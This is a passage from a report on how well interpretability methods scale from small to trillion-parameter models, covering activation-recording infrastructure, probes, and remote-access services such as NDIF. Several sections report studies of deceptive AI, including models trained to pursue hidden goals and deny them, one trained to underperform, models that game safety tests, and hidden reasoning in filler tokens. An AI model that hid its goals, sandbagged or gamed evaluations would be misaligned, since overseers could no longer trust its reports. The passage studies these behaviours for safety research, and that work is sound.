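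Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models learn the same algorithms but represent them differently, from strong universality, where the representations also converge. They read recurring circuits and attention patterns as support for the weak version, but consider the evidence for the strong version fragile. If only the weak version holds, even a complete account of one model may not describe another.

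### Attention design and circuit size

*Architecture, Not Scale* tests whether circuits become more spread out as models grow. The three Pythia models it tests have separate keys and values for each attention head, while the three Qwen2.5 models share them among heads. The paper disables heads one at a time in each model, starting with the most important, until performance on a task falls by 80%.

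The first task is to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. The second is to continue a repeated pattern of random tokens, which relies on induction heads. The third is to complete a factual statement, using only statements that all three models in the family complete correctly. The table shows how many heads had to be disabled.

| Model | Naming the recipient | Repeated pattern | Factual recall |
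|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any trend with size. On every task, Qwen2.5-7B needs fewer heads disabled than the much smaller Pythia-1.4B. This is encouraging for researchers who want to study larger models, because most of the recent ones share keys and values in some way to save memory.

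The head counts are uncertain. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling one set affects seven heads at once, and the counting method may explain part of the concentration. The count for Pythia-6.9B is 93 heads on the shared facts but only 4 on the wider set of facts that the model can recall. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's table gives one head but its text gives eight. The two model families also differ in training data and tokenizer, so isolating the cause would require a pair of models that differ only in attention design.

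The circuit's location does change with model size. Disabling all the attention heads in the first layer reduced factual accuracy by 36% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger models. The most important head in the smallest model was in layer 4. A researcher who had mapped factual recall in the smallest model would have looked in the wrong place in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the result from that model would have been a good guide to the 7-billion-parameter one.

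Every later layer depends on the first, so damaging the first layer could ruin many tasks even if the model neither stores nor recalls facts there. The first layer was also critical for naming the recipient in both larger Qwen2.5 models, which suggests that it does some general-purpose processing. The paper includes no model above 7 billion parameters and no safety-related behaviour, and it leaves open whether a circuit for deception would be equally compact.

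### Rates that rise or fall with size

Researchers should be most careful when extending measured rates from small models to larger ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models 90 open questions on politically sensitive subjects, about which models developed in China often make false statements. They sampled many answers to each question and had another AI model judge them. Larger Qwen3.5 models gave fewer politically motivated falsehoods, so the rate in the smallest would have been a poor estimate for the largest. The probing method did carry over, with all four probe designs separating false answers from truthful ones at an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

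Other rates rise with model size. Wu and Wei cite earlier studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. A researcher with only one small model therefore can't tell whether its rate of bad behaviour is higher or lower than a larger model's.

Testing several model sizes helps when the trend is smooth, as it is for probe error, but the choice of measure can hide such a trend. In the seven Qwen2.5 results, AUROC seems to level off near 1 as model size increases, but error plotted on a logarithmic scale keeps falling along a straight line. Some apparent thresholds may therefore come from the measure rather than the model.

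### What researchers gain from cheap, controllable models

Trott's experiment covered 36 trained models at 16 stages each, or 576 versions. An outside researcher could not do the same with 70-billion-parameter models, even with unlimited GPUs, because developers don't release nine copies of them. Access to saved training stages also lets researchers follow how a property changes during training. Wu and Wei probed saved stages of OLMo 3 7B and found that the error on true and false statements fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released model.

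Researchers can also train a small model themselves and change one part of the training to see its effect, which they can't do if they can only download a finished model. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed material about biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them this knowledge through 10,000 further training steps.

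Even with full control over a small model, researchers may not agree on how it works. Barez and colleagues describe three teams' work on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first team proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm, the second argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and the third showed that both were incomplete. If experts can disagree about networks this small, ease of replication may be a better reason to use small models than the hope of a final explanation. Other teams could challenge the first two explanations partly because they had the resources to repeat the work.

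### Behaviours that small models lack

Some behaviours are missing from the smallest models. In the pattern-repetition test, *Architecture, Not Scale* found no working circuit to study in Pythia-160M. But Qwen2.5-0.5B did the task easily, which shows that the required size can be modest and depends on how the developer built and trained the model.

Deception probably requires more of a model, because a model can't knowingly lie about something it doesn't know. The hint test in *Telling FIBS* worked only with questions that the model answered consistently, and Wu and Wei faced the same problem with sycophancy. They kept only facts that a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant judged correctly, about one pair in eight. This made the comparison between sizes fair, but it removed most of the knowledge that only larger models have. Studies that include small models can therefore miss the cases where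 large models differ most from them.

Researchers can try to work around the problem by training the behaviour into a model that lacks it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Their probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.90 or more on five of the eight. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and only 0.63 on a version trained to underperform at mathematics.

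The team investigated that last case and concluded that the model may not have believed it had the goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once an example of the hidden behaviour appeared in the conversation. Training a model to act on a goal and deny having it may therefore lead it to say something false without lying. Researchers who build deceptive small models as substitutes for capable ones face the same risk and would struggle to notice it from the model's answers alone.

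None of these experiments found a model that had started to scheme on its own. They make it plausible that some dangerous behaviour occurs only in capable models, but they don't show how large a model would have to be.

### Methods that stop scaling

Barez and colleagues divide mechanistic interpretability into six orientations and rate how well each one scales and how well it would hold up against a deceptive model.

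| Orientation | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic: immediate safety uses, such as probes and steering | High | Medium |
| Introspective: models that explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated: AI tools that search for features and circuits | Medium | Low |
| Across time: predicting and shaping behaviour through training | Medium | Unknown |
| Developmental: how abilities form during training | Low | Unknown |
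| Ambitious: complete causal understanding | Low | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, and the survey gives no numerical scale for them, but they suggest a trade-off. The only orientation rated high for robustness to deception is rated low for scalability, and its results so far come mostly from small, controlled settings. The survey describes probes as efficient but coarse, and notes that circuit discovery may take too much compute for the most advanced models. It reports that training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of GPU-hours.

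The two October papers support the high rating for probes. Probe error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family that Wu and Wei tested, and Hollinsworth's best designs worked well on K3. The critics' claim that methods fail at scale is therefore wrong for at least one useful method, though it is stronger for circuits.

Circuits can be difficult to study even when researchers can afford every run. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation in a mixture-of-experts model may change which experts the later layers select. It is then hard to tell whether the output changed because of the patched information or because different experts processed it. A technique that gives a clear result on a dense model such as GPT-2 can therefore give an ambiguous one on K3.

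The largest circuit study that *Architecture, Not Scale* discusses is a 2023 analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by Lieberum and colleagues. The standard techniques still found the components that mattered, but the team could only partly explain what those components represented.

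## What it has taken to study models above 100 billion parameters

Since 2025, several outside teams have examined the internals of models with at least 671 billion parameters, one of them using a single workstation with four GPUs. The computing can cost less than one might expect. Much of the difficulty is getting software to record or change activations while such a model runs at a useful speed.

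### Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek R1

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, released the first public SAEs for a model of this size in 2025. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire trained one on R1's activations from a set of reasoning problems it had compiled, and the other on activations from a large mathematics dataset.

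Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but steering R1 worked only after it had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. Steering some features too strongly also returned R1 to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire had seen neither effect in models without reasoning training, though it had not studied them systematically. The cause may be R1's reasoning training rather than its size, in which case a small reasoning model would have shown the same effects.

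Goodfire says it used its own software to run R1 and train the SAEs, but doesn't say what hardware it ran on. R1's weights take 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, slightly more than eight 80 GB cards can hold.

### Three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire then trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from Moonshot. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train an SAE on a small model, but an SAE on K2 needs billions. Goodfire recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. Recording them at 100 tokens per second, the company's example of a naive speed, would have taken 347 days.

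Companies that serve models to many users run them on inference servers, programs that keep the GPUs as busy as possible. The methods that make these servers fast also make activations hard to record. A server merges tokens from unrelated prompts into one long list, so the researcher has to work out which activation belongs to which prompt. It splits long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one prompt arrive in pieces. It may also replay sequences of GPU instructions prepared in advance, which makes it hard to add a step that decides what to save.

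Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, to save activations without making the model wait:

1. The GPU copies each activation to a reserved area of its own memory, which is quick, and carries on with the next layer.
2. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's ordinary memory.
3. Another process sorts the mixed batch back into individual prompts, labels each activation with its position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

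The engineers also avoided some of the hardest problems by recording activations on existing text, which let the server process many tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. They therefore did not need the prepared instruction sequences, which mainly speed up generation.

The modified server processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines finished the job in six hours and produced about 33 TB of compressed data. The run therefore took about 480 GPU-hours, or roughly $900 at the $1.86 an hour that Khandelwal and colleagues found for reserved A100s. Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs, but even at three times that rate the run would have cost under $3,000. The company estimates that a simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same machines, or about 13,000 GPU-hours, but gives no measurement to support this.

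These figures cover a single layer and leave out storage, SAE training and the engineers' time. K2 has 61 layers, so recording all of them would have taken about 2,000 TB.

Goodfire shows examples of K2's features and of steered reasoning, but no measure of how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The post ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, and the company benefits from looking capable of work that others find hard. The speed, number of machines and running time are consistent with one another, so the account of the recording is believable, but the post is much weaker evidence that the resulting SAE is good.

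### Why splitting a model across GPUs causes trouble

A model that is too large for one GPU usually has each layer's weights divided among several. Each GPU k computes a partial output yₖ from its share of the weights, and the layer's true output is the sum

y = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ.

The GPUs exchange their partial outputs and add them, so that each one starts the next step with a full copy of y.

Suppose two GPUs each compute part of one number in an activation, and the parts are 3 and −1, so the true value is 2. A researcher who reads the first GPU before the GPUs add these parts records 3 instead of 2. After the addition, both GPUs hold 2, so saving it from both uses twice the storage.

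Changing the value takes more care. To add 5, the researcher has to wait until the GPUs' outputs have been summed and then make the change on both GPUs, so that both continue with 7. If only one GPU gets the change, one continues with 7 and the other with 2, and the next layer mixes results from two different activations. If both add 5 before their outputs are summed, the value rises by 10.

Goodfire recorded K2's activations only after this addition, when each of the eight GPUs held the complete value. That works for the running total between layers, but not for individual neurons or attention heads. Each GPU computes different ones, so a researcher who wants them all has to collect them from every GPU. Very large models may also have different layers or experts on different machines, in which case the software must send each intervention to the right machine.

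Fast servers compute attention in small blocks and don't store the full table of how strongly each token attends to the others. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a recording tool that works with such servers. DMI-Lib can't read these attention tables unless someone also rewrites the code that computes attention. Researchers who trace circuits often want these tables, so the software that makes a trillion-parameter model fast enough to study may not store the data they need.

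Recording can also slightly change a model's output. When Yu and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, recording at most points left the output identical to the last bit. Recording some of the values used to compute attention changed it a little at 16-bit precision, because the server could no longer merge the steps on either side. DMI-Lib slowed the processing of prepared batches by only 0.4 to 6.8%. The team, at the University of Maryland, wrote 11,000 lines of code to achieve this.

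### A comparison at 70 billion parameters

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), at Stevens Institute of Technology, worked on the same problem with ordinary university hardware in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*. They used one machine with four 48 GB RTX A6000 cards, whose combined 192 GB of memory can hold Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits.

They wanted to apply the logit lens, which puts an activation from the middle of the model through the model's final output step to see which tokens it already favours. Older code often reruns the model for each layer and converts every activation into scores for the whole vocabulary as it goes. Desai and colleagues save the short activation instead while the model generates text, and convert all of them at the end. For 1,500 tokens and 80 layers of width 8,192, the saved values take

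1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes ≈ 2 GB,

or about 6 GB for the three places they record in each layer. They then keep only the few most likely tokens for each activation.

The 70-billion-parameter model ran at about 20 tokens per second with every layer recorded. This is fast enough to study individual answers, but at that speed, recording as many tokens as Goodfire did would take almost five years. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the new method was up to 41 times as fast as the group's reimplementation of an older tool, which ran out of memory on larger models. The group also found that steering the models had the strongest effect in the middle layers.

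The paper's details need checking before anyone relies on them. The abstract gives speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the measured averages range from 17 to 28.5. The text and a table differ on whether the older tool ran on one GPU or four, and one table's caption still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. Another table reports steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The recording method makes sense and its memory arithmetic is right, but the steering results are hard to trust.

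Even if the reported numbers are accurate, Desai and colleagues obtained them only for dense models on a single machine. Their software doesn't address training, and applying the method to a mixture-of-experts model spread over several servers would need more work.

### A trillion-parameter model on four GPUs

The most encouraging case for academics is *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which studied DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion, on one workstation with three or four H200 GPUs. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety research, paid for the work. Brauer is at Harvard and the initiative, Mayrink Verdun is at MIT and Harvard, and Marks is at Anthropic, so the team had a connection to a large AI company.

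One experiment tested whether a model can do hidden calculations while it processes meaningless text. With a row of dots between the question and its answer, DeepSeek V3 solved 61% of a set of equation problems, compared with 31% without the dots. The logit lens showed intermediate numbers in the activations at the dots. Another AI model, given only the decoded tokens, recovered the hidden values in 82 to 94% of cases.

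The team also copied the stored keys and values for the dots in one addition problem into a second problem. The first problem's answer then rose from 96th to 11th place in DeepSeek V3's ranking of tokens by probability. This experiment, a form of activation patching, ran on three GPUs.

To keep costs down, Brauer and colleagues used other people's 4-bit copies of the models, which left just enough memory for short prompts. They also ran many of the tests that needed only text through a paid service. They saved activations only for the tokens that mattered, about 50 MB per example and 1 TB in all. The last stage of decoding ran on an ordinary processor and took tens of minutes for each set of examples.

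Their results also reduce the concern about studying copies with rounded weights. On DeepSeek V3, both hidden numbers in an addition problem were among the ten strongest number tokens in 63.1% of cases at 4 bits and 63.6% at the model's original 8 bits. The team did not repeat every analysis at the higher precision. All the tasks had simple intermediate values, such as a number or a city, and none involved deliberate concealment by the model. The team also did not identify which attention heads carry the information, so the work is still some way from describing a full circuit.

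### Tests by a government institute

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released *vLLM-Lens*, a free tool that adds recording and steering to vLLM, another popular inference server. According to the announcement, other tools did not support the largest models, could not run across several machines, or were too slow. The institute wanted to study these models partly because of work by Read and colleagues, who found signs that GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 recognised or gamed safety tests but found no such signs in smaller models. If that finding holds up, researchers limited to small models would have missed a behaviour that matters for safety.

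The institute timed three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations, using machines with four H100s each. On Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, the test took 4 minutes 26 seconds on 16 GPUs. That is about 1.2 GPU-hours, which costs a few dollars. On GLM-5, the test took just under six minutes on 20 GPUs.

In a separate test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the tool ran about 8 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face software and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. The team had tuned the tool on the cluster used for the comparison, which may exaggerate its speed advantage. The tool can read and change only the running total between layers, so it suits probes and steering better than circuit tracing.

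The table compares the set-ups.

| Study | Largest model | GPUs | Who provided or funded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, K2 recording | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 80, type not stated | The company |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 4 H200s | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative |
| *vLLM-Lens* tests | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 16 H100s (20 for GLM-5) | Isambard, a public British cluster |
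| Desai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 4 RTX A6000s | Not stated |

FAR.AI has gone further up in size, with its probes on Kimi K3.

### Money and engineering skill

Goodfire's 480 GPU-hours would occupy one eight-GPU server for two and a half days. Several universities own such servers and could have spared one for a weekend. Skill limited this kind of work more than hardware did, because few of those universities would have had the software in 2025, and paying an experienced engineer for the weeks needed to write it would probably have cost more than the GPU time.

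Free tools have since changed that for the most common methods. A researcher who wants to probe or steer Kimi K2.5 no longer has to understand how the server divides its work, and mainly needs access to enough GPUs. Skill still matters for anything the tools don't cover. In April 2026, the British team found that AI coding agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals but could add new recording points to the finished plug-in fairly easily. Newer agents may need less help.

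For the largest models, money again becomes the main limit. Four H200s are enough to run K2 at 4 bits, but K3 needs about twelve. Software written for K2 may also need rethinking because K3 has unusual connections between layers.

Private data can matter too. In *Metacognitive Steering* (2026), Karpf, Reth and colleagues at the company Autopoiesis Sciences steered the trillion-parameter Kimi 2.6 between styles of scientific reasoning. They derived the steering directions from the company's own records of scientists at work, so an outside group with the same GPUs could not repeat the experiment exactly.

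One of their analyses, however, needs little hardware. Karpf and colleagues used only the model's weights to compare the directions each layer's attention writes to with the directions later layers read from. One of these weight matrices has 7,168 × 8,192 numbers, or 117 MB at 16 bits, so a laptop could compare the layers two at a time. The method shows where information could flow, but the team still had to run the model to see whether steering there had any effect.

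### Attempts that nobody reports

Teams that give up on a trillion-parameter model rarely publish anything about it, so these cases show what is possible but not how often teams succeed. They probably make the work look easier than it is.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) is unusual in listing its failed runs along with the successful ones. Feeding saved text through four models took 7.3 GPU-hours. Failed attempts took another 3.5, almost a third of the total, and four of the six ran out of GPU memory. These models fitted on one to three GPUs. A run on sixteen GPUs across four machines can fail in more ways, and each failed hour costs more.

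### What others can reuse

Goodfire released its two SAEs for R1, along with its reasoning dataset. Because most independent researchers can't run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the text that activates each feature most strongly. Its post on K2 doesn't announce a release of the modified server or the SAE. For medium models, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offers one SAE for each model, at layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B model.

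Researchers who want to record or steer activations themselves can choose from several free tools, including DMI-Lib and the plug-in that *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes. The plug-in lets users set the steering separately for each request.

| Release | What it offers | Does the user have to run the large model? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's R1 databases | Example text for each feature | No |
| Goodfire's R1 SAEs | Features for new text, and steering | Yes |
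| Brauer and colleagues' outputs | Decoded tokens for each example | No |
| Brauer and colleagues' code | The decoding method | Yes |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues' FIBS dataset | Labelled conversations for training lie detectors | Yes |
| *vLLM-Lens* | Recording and steering across many GPUs | Yes |

Someone without a large machine can browse R1's features or reanalyse the decoded tokens, but can't test a new prompt or change an activation.

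## Remote access to model internals, tested in benchmarks and a pilot

A researcher without a large machine can still change activations in a large model if someone else hosts the model and runs the experiment. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service from a team at Northeastern University in Boston, does this. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, the team's open-source Python library, and NDIF runs them on its GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduced both in the paper with the count of 184 interpretability studies.

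### How an experiment reaches the model

Most interpretability code runs in the same program as the model, so whoever writes the experiment also has to load the weights and manage the GPUs. NNsight separates these jobs. The researcher's computer holds only an outline of the model, with its layers but no weights. The researcher writes ordinary code for PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, and refers to the model's internal values as if they were already there. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the experiment then goes through four steps:

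1. NNsight turns the code into a graph, which lists the operations and the values each one needs. Some links in the graph read a value from the model, and others write a changed value back.
2. NNsight sends the graph and the prompt to the server.
3. The server runs its loaded copy of the model and carries out each operation when the model reaches the relevant layer.
4. The server returns the values that the researcher marked for saving and discards the rest.

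The paper's example uses Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". At the last token, the code sets three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 and saves the model's output scores. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code, and a single setting, "remote=True", runs it on NDIF instead of the researcher's own GPU.

This example returns a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary at every token in the prompt. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a five-token prompt produces about 1.3 MB of scores at 16 bits per score. If the code picked the most likely token on the server, it would return only a few bytes.

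The graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can't use the activation at layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because the model has to finish layer 10 before it can compute layer 20. Copying an activation from one prompt to another also takes more than one run, but users can bundle several runs into a session. To swap "Italy" into a sentence about France, the server would run the Italy prompt, keep the activation in its memory, run the France prompt with and without the swap, and send back four probabilities. According to NNsight's developer guide, a session waits in the server's queue only once, however many runs it contains.

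The version of NNsight described in the paper first turned the researcher's code into a graph of placeholders. Version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, runs the code alongside the model instead. When the code reads a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed that output, then receives the actual numbers. Researchers can therefore write conditions such as "if this activation is above 5, set the next layer to zero". The code must still follow the order of the layers, so reading layer 5 and then layer 2 causes an error. As before, only saved values return to the user.

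### Sharing one copy of a model

On a conventional cluster, ten students who want to study Llama 3.1 405B at the same time need ten servers with eight H200s each. Each server sits idle while its student reads the results and decides what to try next. NDIF instead runs everyone's experiments on one shared copy of the model, an approach called co-tenancy. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that a task may last only a fraction of a second, whereas conventional clusters are designed for much larger jobs.

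Sharing a model only works if one user's changes can't affect another user's results. Changing an activation affects only the current run, but overwriting a weight would change the model for every later user. NDIF therefore blocks direct access to the weights and accepts only operations that appear on a list kept on the server.

Users can still simulate a change to the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and a researcher wants to know what would happen if the matrix were W + Δ. Because

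(W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx,

the researcher can read x, calculate Δx and add it to the layer's output. For that run, the model behaves as if its weights had changed. This is cheap when Δ is small or has a simple structure, but changing every weight in the model this way would take a Δ as large as the model.

Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare with NDIF, lets researchers run any code on a model. This makes it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each needs a separate one. A company with thousands of GPUs can provide these copies more easily than a public service can.

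Now that NNsight runs code directly instead of executing a graph, the service has to restrict a much broader range of instructions. NNsight's documentation from January 2026 still lists the Python modules permitted in remote experiments, so a researcher whose code depends on an unusual package may have to rewrite it. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* notes that this kind of access lets people study a model without holding its weights, which could also make it useful to developers of closed models.

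### Speed against a conventional cluster

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences, using Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They compared a conventional cluster machine, where the researcher has to load the model, with an NDIF server that already had it loaded. Setup time rose almost in proportion to model size on the conventional machine and was negligible on NDIF. Communication with NDIF added roughly the same delay to each request for all model sizes. Remote execution was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

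In a separate test on a machine with four H100s, NNsight took 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to patch it. A researcher with such a machine can load the model once and then run many experiments, but a remote user waits for the network on every request. If that delay were one second, six requests would cancel out the time saved by not loading the model.

The benefit is much larger for researchers without a suitable machine. Downloading the 810 GB of weights for Llama 3.1 405B takes almost four hours at 60 MB per second, and one academic in the 2024 hardware survey reported waiting days for GPUs. The benchmark includes neither delay. It also provides little information about how long requests to NDIF wait when many people are using it.

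When the Northeastern team ran NNsight and three other libraries on its own machine, most patching times were similar for small models of 1.5 to 8.5 billion parameters, although TransformerLens took about three times as long to load them. In a later test on a 30-billion-parameter model, *vLLM-Lens* was 10.6 times as fast as version 0.6.3 of NNsight's own connection to the vLLM inference server. According to the announcement, a newer NNsight version then in development was about as fast as vLLM-Lens on a single machine. The test didn't cover NNsight's remote execution, where slow software would also delay other users in the queue.

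### The cost of sending activations back

Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, instead has volunteers each host some of a model's layers, much as BitTorrent users each host pieces of a file. A researcher who wants to change an activation downloads it, edits it on their own computer and sends it back for the next layers to use. This keeps researchers' code off other people's machines but requires sending large amounts of data over the network.

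Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with one A6000 GPU and a network connection of about 60 MB per second. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching because it changed the activations and calculated the effect on the server, then returned only the result.

The difference grows with the length of the prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, one layer's activations in Llama 3.1 70B occupy 164 MB at 16 bits. At 60 MB per second, sending them to the researcher takes 2.7 seconds, and sending them back takes another 2.7. A researcher who only wants to know how the swap affected two probabilities can get the answer from NDIF in a few bytes.

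NDIF users have the same problem if they ask for the activations themselves. At 60 MB per second, 1 TB takes about 4.6 hours. The table gives transfer times at that speed for some of the experiments from earlier sections.

| Data to download | Size | Time at 60 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two probabilities after a swap | A few bytes | Almost none |
| Activations for a probe at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, 10,000 examples | 164 MB | 3 seconds |
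| The same for all 80 layers | 13 GB | 4 minutes |
| Gjølbye and colleagues' sampled recordings of reasoning | 3 TB | 14 hours |
| Goodfire's compressed recordings from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking | 33 TB | 6 days |
| Activations from one site for Gemma Scope | 115 TB | 22 days |

The test connection runs at 480 megabits per second, faster than many home connections. A university link ten times as fast would cut the transfer time in the last row to just over two days, but the researcher would still need 115 TB of disk space. Hosted access removes the need for GPU memory, but it saves disk space only if the researcher can reduce the data before it leaves the server.

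### The European pilot

The server software behind NDIF is free, so other institutions can set up their own version. In *eDIF* (European Deep Inference Fabric), Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report a trial at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 as part of a master's programme. The server had eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

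Twenty-nine researchers applied and the team accepted 16, from seven countries. It chose people with interpretability experience whose planned experiments would work on the available hardware. The results therefore provide little evidence about beginners or researchers whose projects were too large for the server.

The paper's abstract says that participants studied "DeepSeek-R1-70B", but its list of models gives the full name as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on R1's outputs. The main pilot therefore tested access to a medium-sized dense model, not the full DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and would not have fitted on the Ansbach server at 8 bits. The team also hosted the larger Llama 4 Maverick on another university's machine but reports little about how people used it.

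Three models occupied all eight GPUs for most of the trial. GPT-2 Small used one, a distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters used two, and the 70-billion-parameter model used five. Different models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 Small, whose weights take about a quarter of a gigabyte at 16 bits, took up a whole 48 GB card. At that precision, the weights of all three models fill about 157 GB of the server's 384 GB. Experiments use some of the rest, but Heithoff and colleagues found that much of the memory still went unused.

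Use grew from a few requests a day in mid-May to more than 700 on the busiest day in late June. That averages one request every two minutes, although they probably came in bursts. The server processed most requests successfully, but models sometimes froze, and some experiments crashed when a model was spread over several GPUs and the code tried to access shared weights.

Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. At 60 MB per second, that is enough time to transfer 108 GB, so the participants either requested very large files or had a slower connection. Heithoff and colleagues do mention limited bandwidth. Participants asked for compressed output, automatic retries and a way to combine steps on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. These would reduce either the amount of data to transfer or the work lost when a transfer fails.

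Those who gave feedback rated the introduction to the service and its ease of use 4.2 out of 5, and its intuitiveness 4.0. About half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person reported more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues say that few participants gave feedback but don't report how many. The time savings would fit a group of just six people, split three, two and one. Such a small group can identify problems with the service, but its average ratings don't reliably show what researchers in general would think.

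Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, both of which fit on a single 24 GB gaming card at 16 bits. They used the medium-sized 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally, even though they had free access to it. This suggests that hardware isn't the only reason small models dominate the literature.

Other explanations are possible. Six weeks is a short time to finish a study, and researchers often test code on a small model before moving to a larger one. Crashes when models were split across GPUs may also have put people off. Some participants asked for larger models, but the most common type of request was for more models, including compact ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3.

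The team also tried to run the service on a cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen and Nuremberg, using a machine with eight AMD GPUs of 192 GB each (1,536 GB in all). Moving the model code from NVIDIA to AMD hardware took only small changes. The cluster's rules caused more trouble. GPUs were assigned for limited periods, but a hosted model has to stay loaded between users. The cluster also didn't allow Docker, which NDIF uses to package and run its components. A university can therefore own enough GPUs for the service and still be unable to offer it on its ordinary cluster.

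### NDIF's current capacity

NDIF's GPUs are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. By mid-2026, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the service had one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each, or 32 GPUs in total. Each A40 has 48 GB of memory, so a four-A40 server can hold the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

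The same page labels the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the full DeepSeek R1 (not a distilled Llama) "warm". Presumably the service keeps hot models loaded and loads warm ones on request. The H200 server can't hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits and R1 at 8 bits together, because their weights would take 1,481 GB and it has 1,128 GB. If a warm model has to load first, the user who requests it loses some of the time saving found in the benchmarks.

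These models are also fairly old, with Llama 3.1 released in 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on the H200 server even at 4 bits, so NDIF would need more hardware to host it in the usual way. The service can load other models on request, including saved stages of a model's training, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Its examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Hosting saved stages could spare researchers a lot of disk space, since each one takes up as much as the finished model.

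NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. Because NNsight also runs on a researcher's own machine, many of those papers may not have used NDIF's hosted models. NDIF doesn't appear to publish a separate figure for studies of models above 100 billion parameters, which would be the best evidence of whether the service changes what outside researchers study.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern $9 million to build NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF also draws on NAIRR, a national programme that gives researchers computing resources, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NDIF lists three software engineers on its team, who do work that each research group would otherwise have to repeat, such as splitting a model across GPUs and keeping it running.

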